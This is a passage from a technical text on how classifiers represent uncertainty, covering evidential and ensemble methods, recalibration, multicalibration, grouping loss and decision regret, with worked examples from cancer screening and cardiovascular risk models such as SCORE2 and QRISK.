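In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose judging the reported distributions by whether they match how the fitted prediction would vary if the model were retrained on new datasets of the same size. They find that evidential networks do not meet this standard. It is a reasonable standard for uncertainty due to the training sample, but it does not measure the spread, because five models that all miss the same differences between inputs could meet it by reporting no variance.

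Some practitioners accept the criticism and use the method anyway. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which infers the relevance of items from users' clicks, treats evidential learning as a heuristic and relies on an entropy reward and early stopping to keep the predicted distribution from collapsing to a point. This defends the variance as a rough signal but gives no reason to trust its size.

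Shen and colleagues propose a different remedy, bootstrap distillation. They train several networks on random subsets of the data and train a single network to imitate the distribution of their predictions. The reported uncertainty now shrinks as the dataset grows, and prediction takes only one pass, but training takes more compute. The reported uncertainty still measures disagreement among models, so it doesn't capture any error they all share.

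### Tests against known label frequencies

Johnson and colleagues also tested several other methods on CIFAR-10H, with the annotators' label frequencies as the true probabilities. Every method had access to the same labels, but only the pair-trained network used them as pairs. The researchers tuned the methods to give held-out labels a high probability. They deliberately did not tune for the quality of the variance, which an ordinary dataset may not allow anyone to compute. The table compares the average reported variance with the actual squared error, both summed over classes, on the original task and on the harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels:

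| Method | Reported, original | Actual, original | Reported, harder | Actual, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Approximate Gaussian process (SNGP) | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Single network, p(1 − p) | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
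| Pair-trained SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

An Epinet adds a random input to a network and measures how much the prediction changes with it. The ensemble's variance was about a quarter of the actual error on the original task and a tenth on the harder one. The actual error nearly tripled between the two tasks, but the ensemble's variance and its ordinary calibration error barely changed, so someone looking only at those two measures would have missed the increase.

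The single network's estimate, p(1 − p), is too high because it assumes that the image fully determines the label. The actual error includes miscalibration as well as spread, which matters for the evidential network. Its calibration error on the original task, summed over the ten classes, was 1.04, compared with 0.02 or 0.03 for the others. Its large error therefore comes partly from bad scores, which recalibration might improve.

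Ahdritz and colleagues ran a related test on the same images, but measured the error in the estimated label noise instead of the spread. An ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308 and an Epinet 0.307, about the same as their own procedure with two labels per image. These similar errors do not mean that an ensemble is as informative as pairs of labels, because the test measures noise by Shannon entropy, and the entropy of two labels is on average at most half the true value. Two labels are still enough to estimate Q(1 − Q), and therefore the spread, without bias.

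Ciosek and colleagues compared an ensemble's variance with V_Q, the true conditional variance, in a simulation with known true probabilities. They trained 20 networks on the same 24 examples, varying only the starting weights. The correlation was 0.10, and it rose to 0.74 after second-order Platt scaling, which uses pairs of labels. They deliberately undertrained the ensemble, so the 0.10 shows that ensemble variance can fail badly but doesn't show how badly it usually fails.

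Benchmarks without repeated labels have to rely on assumptions. One method in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* predicts the total error for each input and subtracts the noise. Because the data contain no repeated measurements, it uses the same noise level for every input. If some inputs are noisier than others, the method counts noise above that level as ignorance. *probly* had to choose separate measures of noise and ignorance for some of the methods it compares, because the papers that proposed those methods never defined them.

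### Ranking inputs and flagging unfamiliar ones

A variance of the wrong size can still rank inputs usefully. Jürgens and colleagues note that this is enough for common applications such as detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing which examples to label next. Ensembles suit detecting unfamiliar inputs because training pushes all the copies towards the same predictions on familiar data but constrains them much less elsewhere, so disagreement suggests that an input may be unlike the training data. But agreement on a familiar input is weak evidence about the spread, as the five models show.

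Shen and colleagues similarly attribute the success of evidential networks to training that makes the sum α + β large on familiar inputs, so that a small sum can indicate an unfamiliar one. In their tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and four sets of unfamiliar images, lowering λ always improved detection. Lowering λ only raises the target for α + β on familiar inputs, so the improvement does not come from a more accurate variance. Networks that imitated an ensemble or a set of bootstrap models did better than the standard evidential networks, especially when the familiar data were CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

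The size of the variance matters when a user compares it with a cost. Ciosek and colleagues simulated a clinic that can refer borderline patients to a panel of specialists. Some of these patients had a true probability near 0.5, and others had a hidden subtype with a probability of 0.12 or 0.88. The raw variance ranked the two groups correctly but was too low for the patients with hidden subtypes, and a stricter referral threshold excluded all of them. Correcting the variance with pairs of labels brought the clinic's results close to the best possible. The same correction works on the output of an ensemble, a Bayesian network or an evidential network, so a team with some repeated labels can keep its existing model.

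## What reduces the spread?

To reduce the spread, a classifier has to give different scores to inputs that now share one. Recalibration cannot do this.

### Why recalibration cannot help

Recalibration replaces the original score S with g(S), so inputs that shared a score still share one afterwards. If g is invertible, inputs with different scores also stay separate, so the average spread does not change.

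If g gives several scores the same value, it merges their level sets. The law of total variance then gives

E[Var(Q | g(S))] = E[V_Q(S)] + E[Var(C | g(S))].

The last term is the variance of the calibrated score across the merged sets. It cannot be negative, so merging never lowers the average spread. For example, merging two calibrated scores of 0.6 and 0.8 that occur equally often adds 0.01.

The best recalibrated forecast is C. For any g, the expected loss is

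E[loss of g(S)] = E[d(g(S), C)] + E[e(C)].

The second term does not depend on g, and the first is zero when g(S) = C. What remains is the refinement loss.

In practice, many recalibration methods merge scores. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, prove that any method that is exactly calibrated on its own fitting data must sort inputs into bins and output the average label of each bin. Isotonic regression does this by merging neighbouring scores when the observed frequency of positives falls as the score rises. With few labels, such reversals often happen by chance, and merging then discards real differences.

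Charpentier and Fernandes Machado ran a simulation with two features and known true probabilities. Recalibration removed almost all the calibration loss from three different scores but left the grouping loss essentially unchanged. A logistic model that used both features had a much lower grouping loss than one that used a single feature, and coarsening a score raised its grouping loss.

Recalibration can make forecasts worse on real data, because analysts have to estimate g. In the same paper's test on a small credit dataset, recalibration lowered a logistic regression's log-loss from 0.73 to 0.55 but raised a random forest's from 0.52 to 0.63.

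### Scores that use more of the input

Let C₁ be the average true probability given some facts about the input, such as age, and let C₂ be the average given those facts and others, such as age and a test result. Both are calibrated scores. C₁ is the average of C₂ over inputs with the same age, so

Var(C₂) = Var(C₁) + E[(C₂ − C₁)²].

The average spread of a calibrated score is Var(Q) minus the variance of the score. Using the additional facts therefore lowers the average spread by E[(C₂ − C₁)²]. If a test result divides the cancer patients with a score of 0.6 into two equal groups with average risks of 0.8 and 0.4, their average spread falls by 0.04, from 0.16 to 0.12.

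This result assumes that the second score makes full use of the additional facts. A network that receives the test result but does not use it will not reduce the spread. The spread at a particular score can also rise while the average spread falls, because the new information can change which inputs have that score. For example, suppose everyone with a score of 0.6 has a true risk of exactly 0.6. If better information moves a group of patients with different true risks from 0.5 to 0.6, the spread at 0.6 rises above zero.

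Boosting, which adds many small models one after another, uses more of the input at each step. If every step produced the best prediction possible from the small models added so far, each step would lower the Brier score by the average squared change in the prediction. Real boosting only approximates this, so Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend recalibrating after the last step. They warn that recalibrating at every step can merge scores that were usefully different.

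Adding a fact that was never part of the input lowers the irreducible loss instead, because it changes Q itself.

### Choosing models by the loss left after recalibration

Two classifiers that predict the same labels from the same inputs have the same irreducible loss, so their refinement losses differ by the same amount as their grouping losses. If their Brier scores after perfect recalibration are 0.150 and 0.142, the average spread of the second is smaller by 0.008, although both spreads remain unknown. One label per input is therefore enough to choose the model with the smaller spread.

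Berta and colleagues apply this idea to early stopping, where engineers keep the network from the best epoch (one pass through the training data). After each epoch, they fit temperature scaling on validation data and record the remaining loss. They keep the network from the epoch with the lowest remaining loss and use its recalibrated scores.

The ordinary validation loss can favour a different epoch. Late in training, a network may separate the training examples almost perfectly. It can then lower its training loss further only by making its scores more extreme, which makes it overconfident on new data even if it is still getting better at telling inputs apart. In one example, with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the calibration and refinement losses reached their minima at different epochs, and the method selected a later epoch than ordinary early stopping did.

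Berta and colleagues tested the method with two kinds of network on three image datasets, training each network ten times per dataset. Temperature scaling after ordinary early stopping lowered the test log-loss. Choosing the epoch by the loss after scaling lowered it further, and more consistently than choosing by accuracy did.

Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it may leave some miscalibration, which the method counts as refinement loss. Isotonic regression can correct more kinds of miscalibration but is more likely to overfit the validation data. With either function, the method only selects among models that training has already produced.

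### Multicalibration

Multicalibration instead searches for differences that a classifier has missed. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They were concerned about cases such as a lender giving everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That forecast can be calibrated for the community and still lead the lender to deny loans to members who are likely to repay.

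The method starts with a collection of groups, which may overlap. Membership must be computable from the input, as it is for "over 60" or "women with a positive test". A classifier is α-multicalibrated if, for every group G and score s,

| E[Q | S = s, X in G] − s | ≤ α,

apart from a small fraction of each group. The algorithm is a loop:

1. Round the scores to a fixed set of values.
2. For each group and score, compare the score with the frequency of positives among the group's members with that score.
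3. If the two differ by more than α, shift those members' scores by the difference.
4. Repeat until no large differences remain.

Suppose 10% of patients have a score of 0.6. Half of them are aged over 60, and 80% of the older patients are positive, compared with 40% of the younger ones. The loop moves the older patients to 0.8 and the younger ones to 0.4. Each correction shifts 5% of the population by 0.2, which lowers the average squared distance from Q by 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002. The loop then has to check again, because the older patients have joined others who already had a score of 0.8, and correcting one group can create an error in an overlapping group.

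The loop must stop after a limited number of corrections, for the same reason that Roth and colleagues' procedure for reconciling two models does. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that multicalibrating an existing predictor raises its squared error by less than 6α, and that any large change to its predictions is an improvement. If the classifier was already calibrated, its average squared distance from Q consisted entirely of spread, so the corrections reduce the spread. Otherwise, ordinary recalibration might have achieved some or all of the improvement.

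### The spread inside the listed groups

Multicalibration corrects the average in each group, but the true probabilities of the group's members can still vary around that average. Suppose everyone in four equally large groups has a score of 0.7, and their true probabilities are as follows:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 60 or under | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The average true probability is 0.7 for women, men, older people and younger people. The classifier is perfectly multicalibrated for these groups, yet every score is off by 0.1 and the spread is 0.01. Adding the four combinations of age and sex to the list of groups would remove this spread, but each combination could contain people with different true probabilities.

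The list of groups cannot grow without limit. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) points out that for any imperfect predictor one can nearly always construct a group that violates multicalibration, such as the cases it got wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues rule out groups that are identifiable only after the outcomes are known. In their example, a forecaster correctly predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. The mayor of the rainier city complains that its sunny days had higher forecast chances of rain than the other city's sunny days, but nobody could have identified those days in advance.

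Checking every group takes time proportional to the number of groups. A structured collection, such as all small decision trees, may allow a faster search. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this search is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning. Weak agnostic learning means finding a rule that correlates at least slightly with the labels whenever the collection contains one that correlates well with them.

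### Testing whether another model can predict the loss

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) connects multicalibration to a test that doesn't require a list of groups. If the true probability at an input equals the score S, the expected Brier loss there is S(1 − S). The test is whether a second model, given the input and the score, can predict the actual loss more accurately than this formula. The second model's advantage is how much it lowers the mean squared error of the loss prediction.

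The test works because of an identity for 0-or-1 labels:

(Y − S)² − S(1 − S) = (1 − 2S)(Y − S).

The left side is the formula's error. A model can predict this error only if it can predict Y − S, which requires finding inputs where the score is systematically too high or too low. Gollakota and colleagues prove that an advantage of a implies a multicalibration error of at least a/2, for groups or weights derived from the second model. Conversely, a multicalibration error of m allows a slightly adjusted loss predictor to gain an advantage of at least m². Predicting the loss is therefore about as hard as finding a failure of multicalibration.

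The advantage also gives a lower bound on the spread. For a calibrated classifier, the best possible loss predictor would know Q, and the identity implies that its advantage would be

E[(1 − 2S)² V_Q(S)].

No other loss predictor can have a larger advantage. In the cancer example, S(1 − S) is 0.24 for everyone with a score of 0.6, but the expected loss is 0.16 in the high-risk half and 0.32 in the low-risk half. A loss predictor that separates the halves has an advantage of 0.08² = 0.0064. Dividing this by (1 − 2S)² = 0.04 gives the spread of 0.16.

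The test is uninformative at a score of 0.5, where the Brier score is 0.25 whatever the label. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several proper scoring rules that are uninformative at different scores. Analysts should also recalibrate the classifier first, because otherwise the second model can gain an advantage from ordinary miscalibration. They can then fit any standard regression model to the losses and measure its advantage on new data.

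Gollakota and colleagues tried four kinds of loss predictor on six kinds of classifier, using two tabular datasets about bank customers. The loss predictors' advantage was larger for classifiers with a higher calibration error in their worst group. The advantage was negligible, even within subgroups, for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall. As with the region estimator, a negligible advantage shows that the loss predictor found no pattern, but the spread could still be large.

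A second model with additional information may do better than the first. For example, a hospital could use its own patients' histories to test a network trained on X-rays. Some of the second model's advantage might then come from facts that are not in the X-ray, which the network could not have used.

Some networks have a separate output trained to predict their own loss. The theorem implies that if, at the end of training, this output predicts the loss much better than the formula does, the main prediction still has correctable errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the result to classifiers that may decline to answer, since they need to predict which of their answers are wrong.

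### Combining models

Two classifiers may pick up on different things about an input, so combining them can reduce the spread. However, averaging their scores can break calibration even if both are calibrated. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, two classifiers each give a score of 0.25 or 0.75, and all four combinations are equally common:

| First score | Second score | Average score | Frequency of positives |
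|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Each classifier is calibrated on its own. For example, inputs with a first score of 0.25 are positive either 0% or 50% of the time, depending on the second score, and 25% of the time overall. But when both scores are 0.25, their average is also 0.25, although none of these inputs are positive. The averaged score is underconfident because agreement between the classifiers is stronger evidence than either score alone.

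If the frequencies in the table are also the true probabilities, the losses for the Brier score are:

| Forecast | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either classifier | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Average | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.15625 |
| Recalibrated average | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Averaging removes the whole spread and adds a smaller calibration loss, which recalibration then removes. The averaged forecast is better even before recalibration, but someone who looked only at calibration error would have rejected it.

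Averaging two classifiers' scores can also discard information. If the classifiers give one input scores of 0.2 and 0.6 and another input 0.6 and 0.2, both inputs average 0.4, even if their true probabilities differ. Stacking avoids this by training another model on the pair of scores. With unlimited data, the best prediction from the pair has an average spread no larger than that of either classifier.

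With limited data, combining models may not help. On the credit dataset, averaging and stacking the logistic regression and the random forest both gave a Brier score of 0.17, the same as the forest alone. Recalibrating the average raised its log-loss from 0.52 to 0.75.

### More groups need more data

As with small regions, correcting a group's score adds estimation noise. Suppose a group has a score of 0.7 but a true frequency of 0.6. Replacing the score with the frequency among n labels removes a squared error of 0.01 but adds a variance of 0.24/n, so the correction helps on average only if n is more than 24. If the true frequency is 0.68, n must be more than about 540. An analyst needs enough labels for each group at each score separately.

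Theoretical guarantees require more data because they cover all groups at once. The sample size in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' theorem grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows as α^(−5.5), where α is the permitted error, so halving α takes about 45 times as much data. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that later work has established an optimal rate of ε^(−3), where ε is an error averaged over scores. Standard boosting methods need at least ε^(−4). Halving ε therefore takes 8 times as much data at the optimal rate and at least 16 times as much with standard boosting.

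Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, show how group-specific corrections can fail. They used survey answers from 4,591 Americans to predict opinions about AI's impact on a five-point scale. Each prediction was a set of answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. This guarantee differs from calibrated probabilities but has the same problem with small groups. The 12 groups, defined by race and education, each had between 32 and 355 cases for setting a threshold.

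With one threshold for everyone, the gap in coverage between the best- and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points over 100 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds for each group widened it to 14.7 points. Averaging each group's coverage over the splits before comparing groups gives a range of only 86.7% to 92.3%, so much of the measured gap comes from sampling noise. With 32 cases, an observed coverage rate near 90% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a separate threshold can easily overcorrect.

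Rafe and Das also tried a weighted average of the two thresholds, with a weight of n/(n + 50) on the group's own threshold and the rest on the common one. The weight was 0.39 for the smallest group and 0.88 for the largest, and the gap was 13.3 points, slightly smaller than with a single threshold. Statisticians call this approach partial pooling. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) review it in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* as a middle ground between ignoring groups and fitting a separate model to each, and note that small groups are hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance.

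### Does multicalibration improve well-trained models?

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two language and two image datasets, with 10 to 20 groups in each, and measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group. On tabular data, the algorithms did not improve on simple neural networks trained in the ordinary way. They helped classifiers that were badly calibrated to begin with, as well as some large vision and language models. The algorithms needed extensive tuning to avoid overfitting, and Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which have no settings to tune, sometimes did almost as well.

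Results from Meta are more favourable. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the company uses on hundreds of models. It trains boosted decision trees on the input features and the current score, uses them to correct the score, and repeats this with the corrected score. Because the trees can split on both the score and the features, they can find a group at a particular score without being given a list of groups. The method stops when the loss on validation data no longer falls, and it leaves the classifier unchanged if the first round does not help.

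In live tests, this method significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. In a separate comparison of more than 120 models, it improved log-loss for 88.7% of them and the area under the precision-recall curve for 76.7%. The improvement in area is better evidence of a smaller spread, because the area depends only on how a classifier ranks inputs, and a strictly increasing recalibration function cannot change that ranking. The method must therefore have separated or reordered inputs in a useful way.

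The two studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Hansen and colleagues tested whether holding back training data for multicalibration is worthwhile. Tax and colleagues compared their method with Platt scaling, which does not use the features, and did not report results from retraining the original models on the same additional data. Platt scaling can also be a weak baseline. In one census-data test in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), it raised the multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.406, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032. Three rounds of boosted trees reached 0.042.

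How much a correction helps also depends on how large the classifier's errors are before it. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) found corrections especially useful for classifiers trained on incomplete or indirect labels, which started with larger errors. But good overall accuracy does not guarantee small errors in every group. In the simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), flexible models such as random forests often had lower squared error than a linear model but no less bias in subgroups.

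Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that a method like Meta's achieves multicalibration if its component models can restrict a correction to a chosen range of scores and if it rounds the scores once at the end. Rounding only once, rather than at every step, makes tuning easier, but the component models have to be more flexible and so need more data.

These group-level measures can't replace a comparison of refinement losses. A team deciding how to use its labels can train one classifier on all the training data and another on part of it, reserving the rest for multicalibration. It can then recalibrate both and compare their Brier scores on new cases. The gap between the scores is the difference in average spread, apart from estimation error and any remaining miscalibration.

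## When does the spread change a decision?

The spread changes a decision only if inputs with the same score have true probabilities that make different actions best. The loss from ignoring the spread depends on how far those probabilities are from the point where the best action changes.

### Thresholds and avoidable loss

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient who may have cancer. Treating a healthy patient costs a, and leaving a sick patient untreated costs b. If the true probability of cancer is q, the expected cost is (1 − q)a with treatment and qb without it. Treatment is the better choice when q is above the threshold

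t = a/(a + b).

If the two errors are equally bad, t is 0.5. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, t is 0.1. Choosing units so that a + b = 1 simplifies the calculations. An unnecessary treatment then has a loss of t, a missed cancer has a loss of 1 − t, and the expected loss for a patient is |q − t| higher with the wrong decision than with the right one.

In the cancer example, where half the patients have a true risk of 1.0 and half have 0.2 but all get a score of 0.6, a doctor who sees only the score treats everyone when t = 0.5. This is right for the high-risk half but adds an avoidable loss of 0.3 for each person in the low-risk half, so the avoidable loss, which decision theorists call regret, averages 0.15 per person. When t = 0.15, treatment is right for both halves and the regret is zero, although the spread is still 0.16.

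### What a calibrated score guarantees

Simeone (2026) explains in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that a calibrated score leads to the best decisions anyone can make from the score alone. Someone who sees only the score has to treat everyone with the same score alike. The expected loss from an action is linear in the probability, so its average over those people depends only on their average probability, which equals the score if the classifier is calibrated. The best action for one person with a true probability of 0.6 is therefore also the best single action for everyone with a score of 0.6. The result holds for any number of actions and outcomes, and Simeone credits it to a 2021 paper by Zhao, Kim and colleagues.

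For the same reason, the clinic can use the score to predict its average loss correctly. At t = 0.5, treating people with a score of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 per person. The clinic will find the same average in its records, because 40% of the people it treats turn out to be healthy. A doctor who knew the true risks would treat only the high-risk half, and the average loss would be 0.05, but the clinic's records do not show that this improvement was possible. In Simeone's terms, decisions based on a calibrated predictor are optimal on average but not for each observation.

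### Bounds on the regret

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* divides the regret at each score into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to the spread. If the score and the calibrated score C are on opposite sides of the threshold t, the calibration regret is |C − t|. Otherwise it is zero. At t = 0.5, a score of 0.9 has no calibration regret if 70% of the cases with that score are positive, while a score of 0.55 with 45% positives has a calibration regret of 0.05, although its calibration error is half as large. Recalibration removes the calibration regret. If C rises with the score, moving the threshold works equally well, but choosing the new threshold also requires knowing the calibration curve.

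The grouping regret is what remains after recalibration. It equals

½(E[|Q − t| | S = s] − |C − t|),

so it depends on the whole distribution of true probabilities at that score. The paper derives bounds that require only the spread V:

max(0, V − V₀) ≤ grouping regret ≤ ½(√(V + (C − t)²) − |C − t|).

V₀ is the largest spread possible when every true probability is on the same side of the threshold as C. It is (1 − C)(C − t) if C is above t and C(t − C) if C is below. At t = 0.5, this is the limit derived earlier for a classifier with optimal accuracy. If the spread is larger than V₀, some people's true probabilities are on the opposite side of the threshold from C, and the lower bound gives the smallest possible resulting loss. The upper bound holds because the average distance between Q and t is at most the root-mean-square distance, √(V + (C − t)²).

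For the people with a score of 0.6 in the cancer example, the bounds are:

| Threshold | Decision from the score | Lower bound | Actual regret | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Treat | 0 | 0 | 0.076 |
| 0.3 | Treat | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | Treat | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.156 |
| 0.6 | Either | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | Do not treat | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.124 |

The regret is largest when the threshold equals the calibrated score. It then lies between V and ½√V, so even a small spread can matter. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the regret could be as high as 0.025.

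The spread can cause harm even when the lower bound is zero. In the earlier population, in which 31% of people have no risk and the rest have a risk of 0.87, the score and the spread are the same as in the cancer example. But at t = 0.15, the people with no risk receive unnecessary treatment, and the regret is 0.046 instead of zero.

### Recalibrate or retrain?

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* turns these formulas into a procedure for someone who already has a trained model and knows the costs:

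1. Estimate the calibration regret from the calibration curve, and the grouping regret as the midpoint between its two bounds.
2. If the total is close to zero, keep the model. If its decisions are still not good enough, collect more informative features.
3. If most of the regret comes from miscalibration, recalibrate.
4. If most of it comes from grouping, compare the estimated gain with the cost of retraining, including the risk of deploying a changed model.
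5. After any change, repeat the estimate, because retraining can make a model worse.

The region method finds only part of the spread, so the true regret can exceed the calculated upper bound. The lower bound is still valid, apart from sampling error. With the imperfect regions described earlier for the cancer example, the estimated spread is 0.04 instead of 0.16, and the calculated bounds at t = 0.5 are 0 and 0.062. Their midpoint is 0.031, about a fifth of the actual regret. A small estimate is therefore weak evidence that a model needs no retraining.

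The paper tested the estimates on hate-speech detection, where a platform has to weigh missed hate speech against wrongly flagged posts. It combined six pretrained models with 14 datasets and 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, then measured how much nine methods improved the decisions. Five were recalibration methods. The other four were retraining the last layer, two kinds of stacking, and grouping loss adaptive recalibration (the region-based correction described earlier).

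The estimated calibration regret predicted the gain from isotonic recalibration with an r² of 0.88 (the share of the variation that a straight line explains), while the ECE and similar measures predicted it very poorly. The estimated grouping regret predicted the additional gain from the four methods that go beyond recalibration with an r² of about 0.5, compared with at most 0.1 for calibration errors, the Brier score and the AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks cases). The total estimated regret predicted the gain from retraining the last layer with an r² of 0.83. The actual gains beyond recalibration tended to be larger than the estimates, as one would expect if the region method misses part of the spread.

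The comparison with ordinary metrics somewhat favors the regret estimates. A model's ECE on a dataset is the same at all 11 thresholds, so it cannot account for changes in the gain from one threshold to another. The experiment also defined its utilities so that the total at stake was 1/t, which makes decisions at t = 0.01 count about 100 times as much as those at t = 0.99. Only the regret estimates include this factor. The results are good evidence that a useful measure has to take the threshold into account, but the size of the regret estimates' advantage depends on these choices.

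The experiments also suggest that better recalibration methods would improve decisions only a little more. Isotonic regression, one of the simplest methods, improved decisions more than the other four recalibration methods and was at least ten times as fast. Stacking and retraining the last layer both gave larger gains, but stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

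### Calibrated models that disagree about a patient

In medicine, the spread becomes visible when two models give the same patient different risks. If both models are calibrated, each one's root-mean-square distance from the true probability is the square root of its average spread. The distance between the two models cannot exceed the sum of these distances:

√E[(S₁ − S₂)²] ≤ √E[V₁] + √E[V₂].

If two calibrated models typically differ by 4 percentage points, at least one of them is typically off by 2 points or more. We can conclude this without any outcomes beyond those used to check calibration.

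Doctors can use SCORE2, a European model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, through an online calculator or a printed chart that rounds the patient's age and combines two cholesterol measurements into one. *Using SCORE2 with a risk chart or online calculator* found that both versions agreed well with the observed incidence and that the calculator ranked patients slightly better. But the two could give substantially different estimates for the same person, especially at higher risks, because the chart gives the same risk to people whom the calculator distinguishes.

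*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (2026) compared five models for deep vein thrombosis. Two of them, an unpenalized logistic regression and a neural network, were well calibrated and had the same AUC, 0.84. The paper reports that predictions for individuals varied greatly across the five models. Some of that variation came from miscalibration in the other models.

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, measured how often such differences change a treatment decision. They used the records of 3.9 million patients in England, where guidelines made people eligible for statins at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10%. Their basic model had the same variables as QRISK2, the tool then in use. A larger model added further risk factors, such as anxiety, alcohol abuse and the number of recent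 prescriptions. The two models ranked patients almost equally well, but they often disagreed near the threshold:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the larger model for patients at 9–10% in the basic model (middle 95%) | 7.7–16.1% | 8.3–13.8% |
| Patients at 9–10% who moved above the threshold | 23% | 19% |
| Patients at 10–11% who moved below it | 54% | 31% |
| All patients above 10% who moved below it | 5% | 3% |

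The basic model's 95% confidence intervals did not show this. For women with a predicted risk of 9–10%, the average interval ran from 9.1% to 9.9%, because the intervals reflected only the uncertainty about the average risk of people with the same recorded facts.

Pate and colleagues plotted calibration only for an intermediate model, so they did not show that both of these models were calibrated. But they fitted both in the same way to the same patients, so a large difference in calibration is unlikely. They also estimated the effects of the added factors precisely. For example, women with more than 50 prescription items in the previous year had 1.55 times the risk of other women (confidence interval 1.51 to 1.59). Much of the disagreement therefore probably reflects real differences among patients with the same score in the basic model.

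Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) compared 19 models in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*. Of the patients with a risk above 7.5% according to QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, 57.8% would fall below that threshold with another of the models. But many of those models counted patients who had left the study early as free of disease, and so underestimated risk. The figure therefore reflects miscalibration as well as spread, and greatly overstates how often calibrated models would disagree.

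Small datasets can also cause disagreement. Riley and Collins (2023) found, in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, that they often make individual risk estimates unstable. Large differences in probability need not change the decision. In *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, many models differed strongly in their predictions for individuals but agreed on the classification of more than 70% of patients, so the decision could still differ for almost 30%.

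### Using disagreement to improve both models

The procedure of Roth and colleagues for reconciling two models, described earlier, uses such disagreement to improve them. Their proof also gives a minimum size for each improvement. Suppose the models differ by more than ε for a share α of patients. These patients form two groups, depending on which model gives the higher risk. The larger group contains at least α/2 of all patients, and within it the models' average predictions differ by more than ε. The observed frequency in that group must therefore be at least ε/2 away from one of the two averages. Shifting that model's predictions to match the frequency lowers its Brier score by at least

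(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

If 10% of patients receive risks from two models that differ by more than 5 percentage points, one model must be off by at least 2.5 points on average for a group containing at least 5% of all patients. Correcting this may lower the Brier score by only 0.00003, too little to notice when comparing the models' overall scores. But if about 10% of the group have the disease, an error of 2.5 points is twice the standard error with 600 outcomes from the group. Getting that many outcomes takes about 12,000 patients in total, far fewer than the English studies had.

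The corrected model may no longer be a simple regression or a printable chart. Roth and colleagues note that equally accurate models can continue to give different predictions when analysts restrict themselves to a particular class of models.

Near a threshold, two models that closely agree may still lead to different decisions. A patient given risks of 9.8% and 10.2%, for example, would be offered statins under one model but not the other. According to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Du and colleagues extended the method in 2024 so that the models also agree on the best action for each person. Where the models still disagree about someone, Roth and colleagues suggest that decision-makers could use the more favourable prediction, which is practical because such cases are rare.

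### Policies judged by their totals

For some purposes, a health service that judges its policies by total costs and total cases doesn't need the right probability for each patient. If it wants to know how many hospital beds it will need, or what it will cost to treat everyone with a score above 0.5, calibrated scores give the right answer whatever the spread. The spread is also irrelevant if the service has to treat everyone with the same score alike.

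The reply is less convincing when the service could use better predictions, because regret is part of the total. Suppose 1,000 people have a score of 0.6 and the two errors are equally bad. Treating all of them means 400 unnecessary treatments. Treating only the high-risk half, all of whom have cancer, means no unnecessary treatments and 100 missed cancers, a quarter as many errors. So even a service that cares only about the total has a reason to reduce the spread wherever it crosses the threshold.

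Totals also don't show who is harmed. When the clinic treats everyone with a score of 0.6, all the unnecessary treatments go to the low-risk half. If the people in that half have something in common, such as their age or where they live, they can reasonably object to a policy that works well on average.

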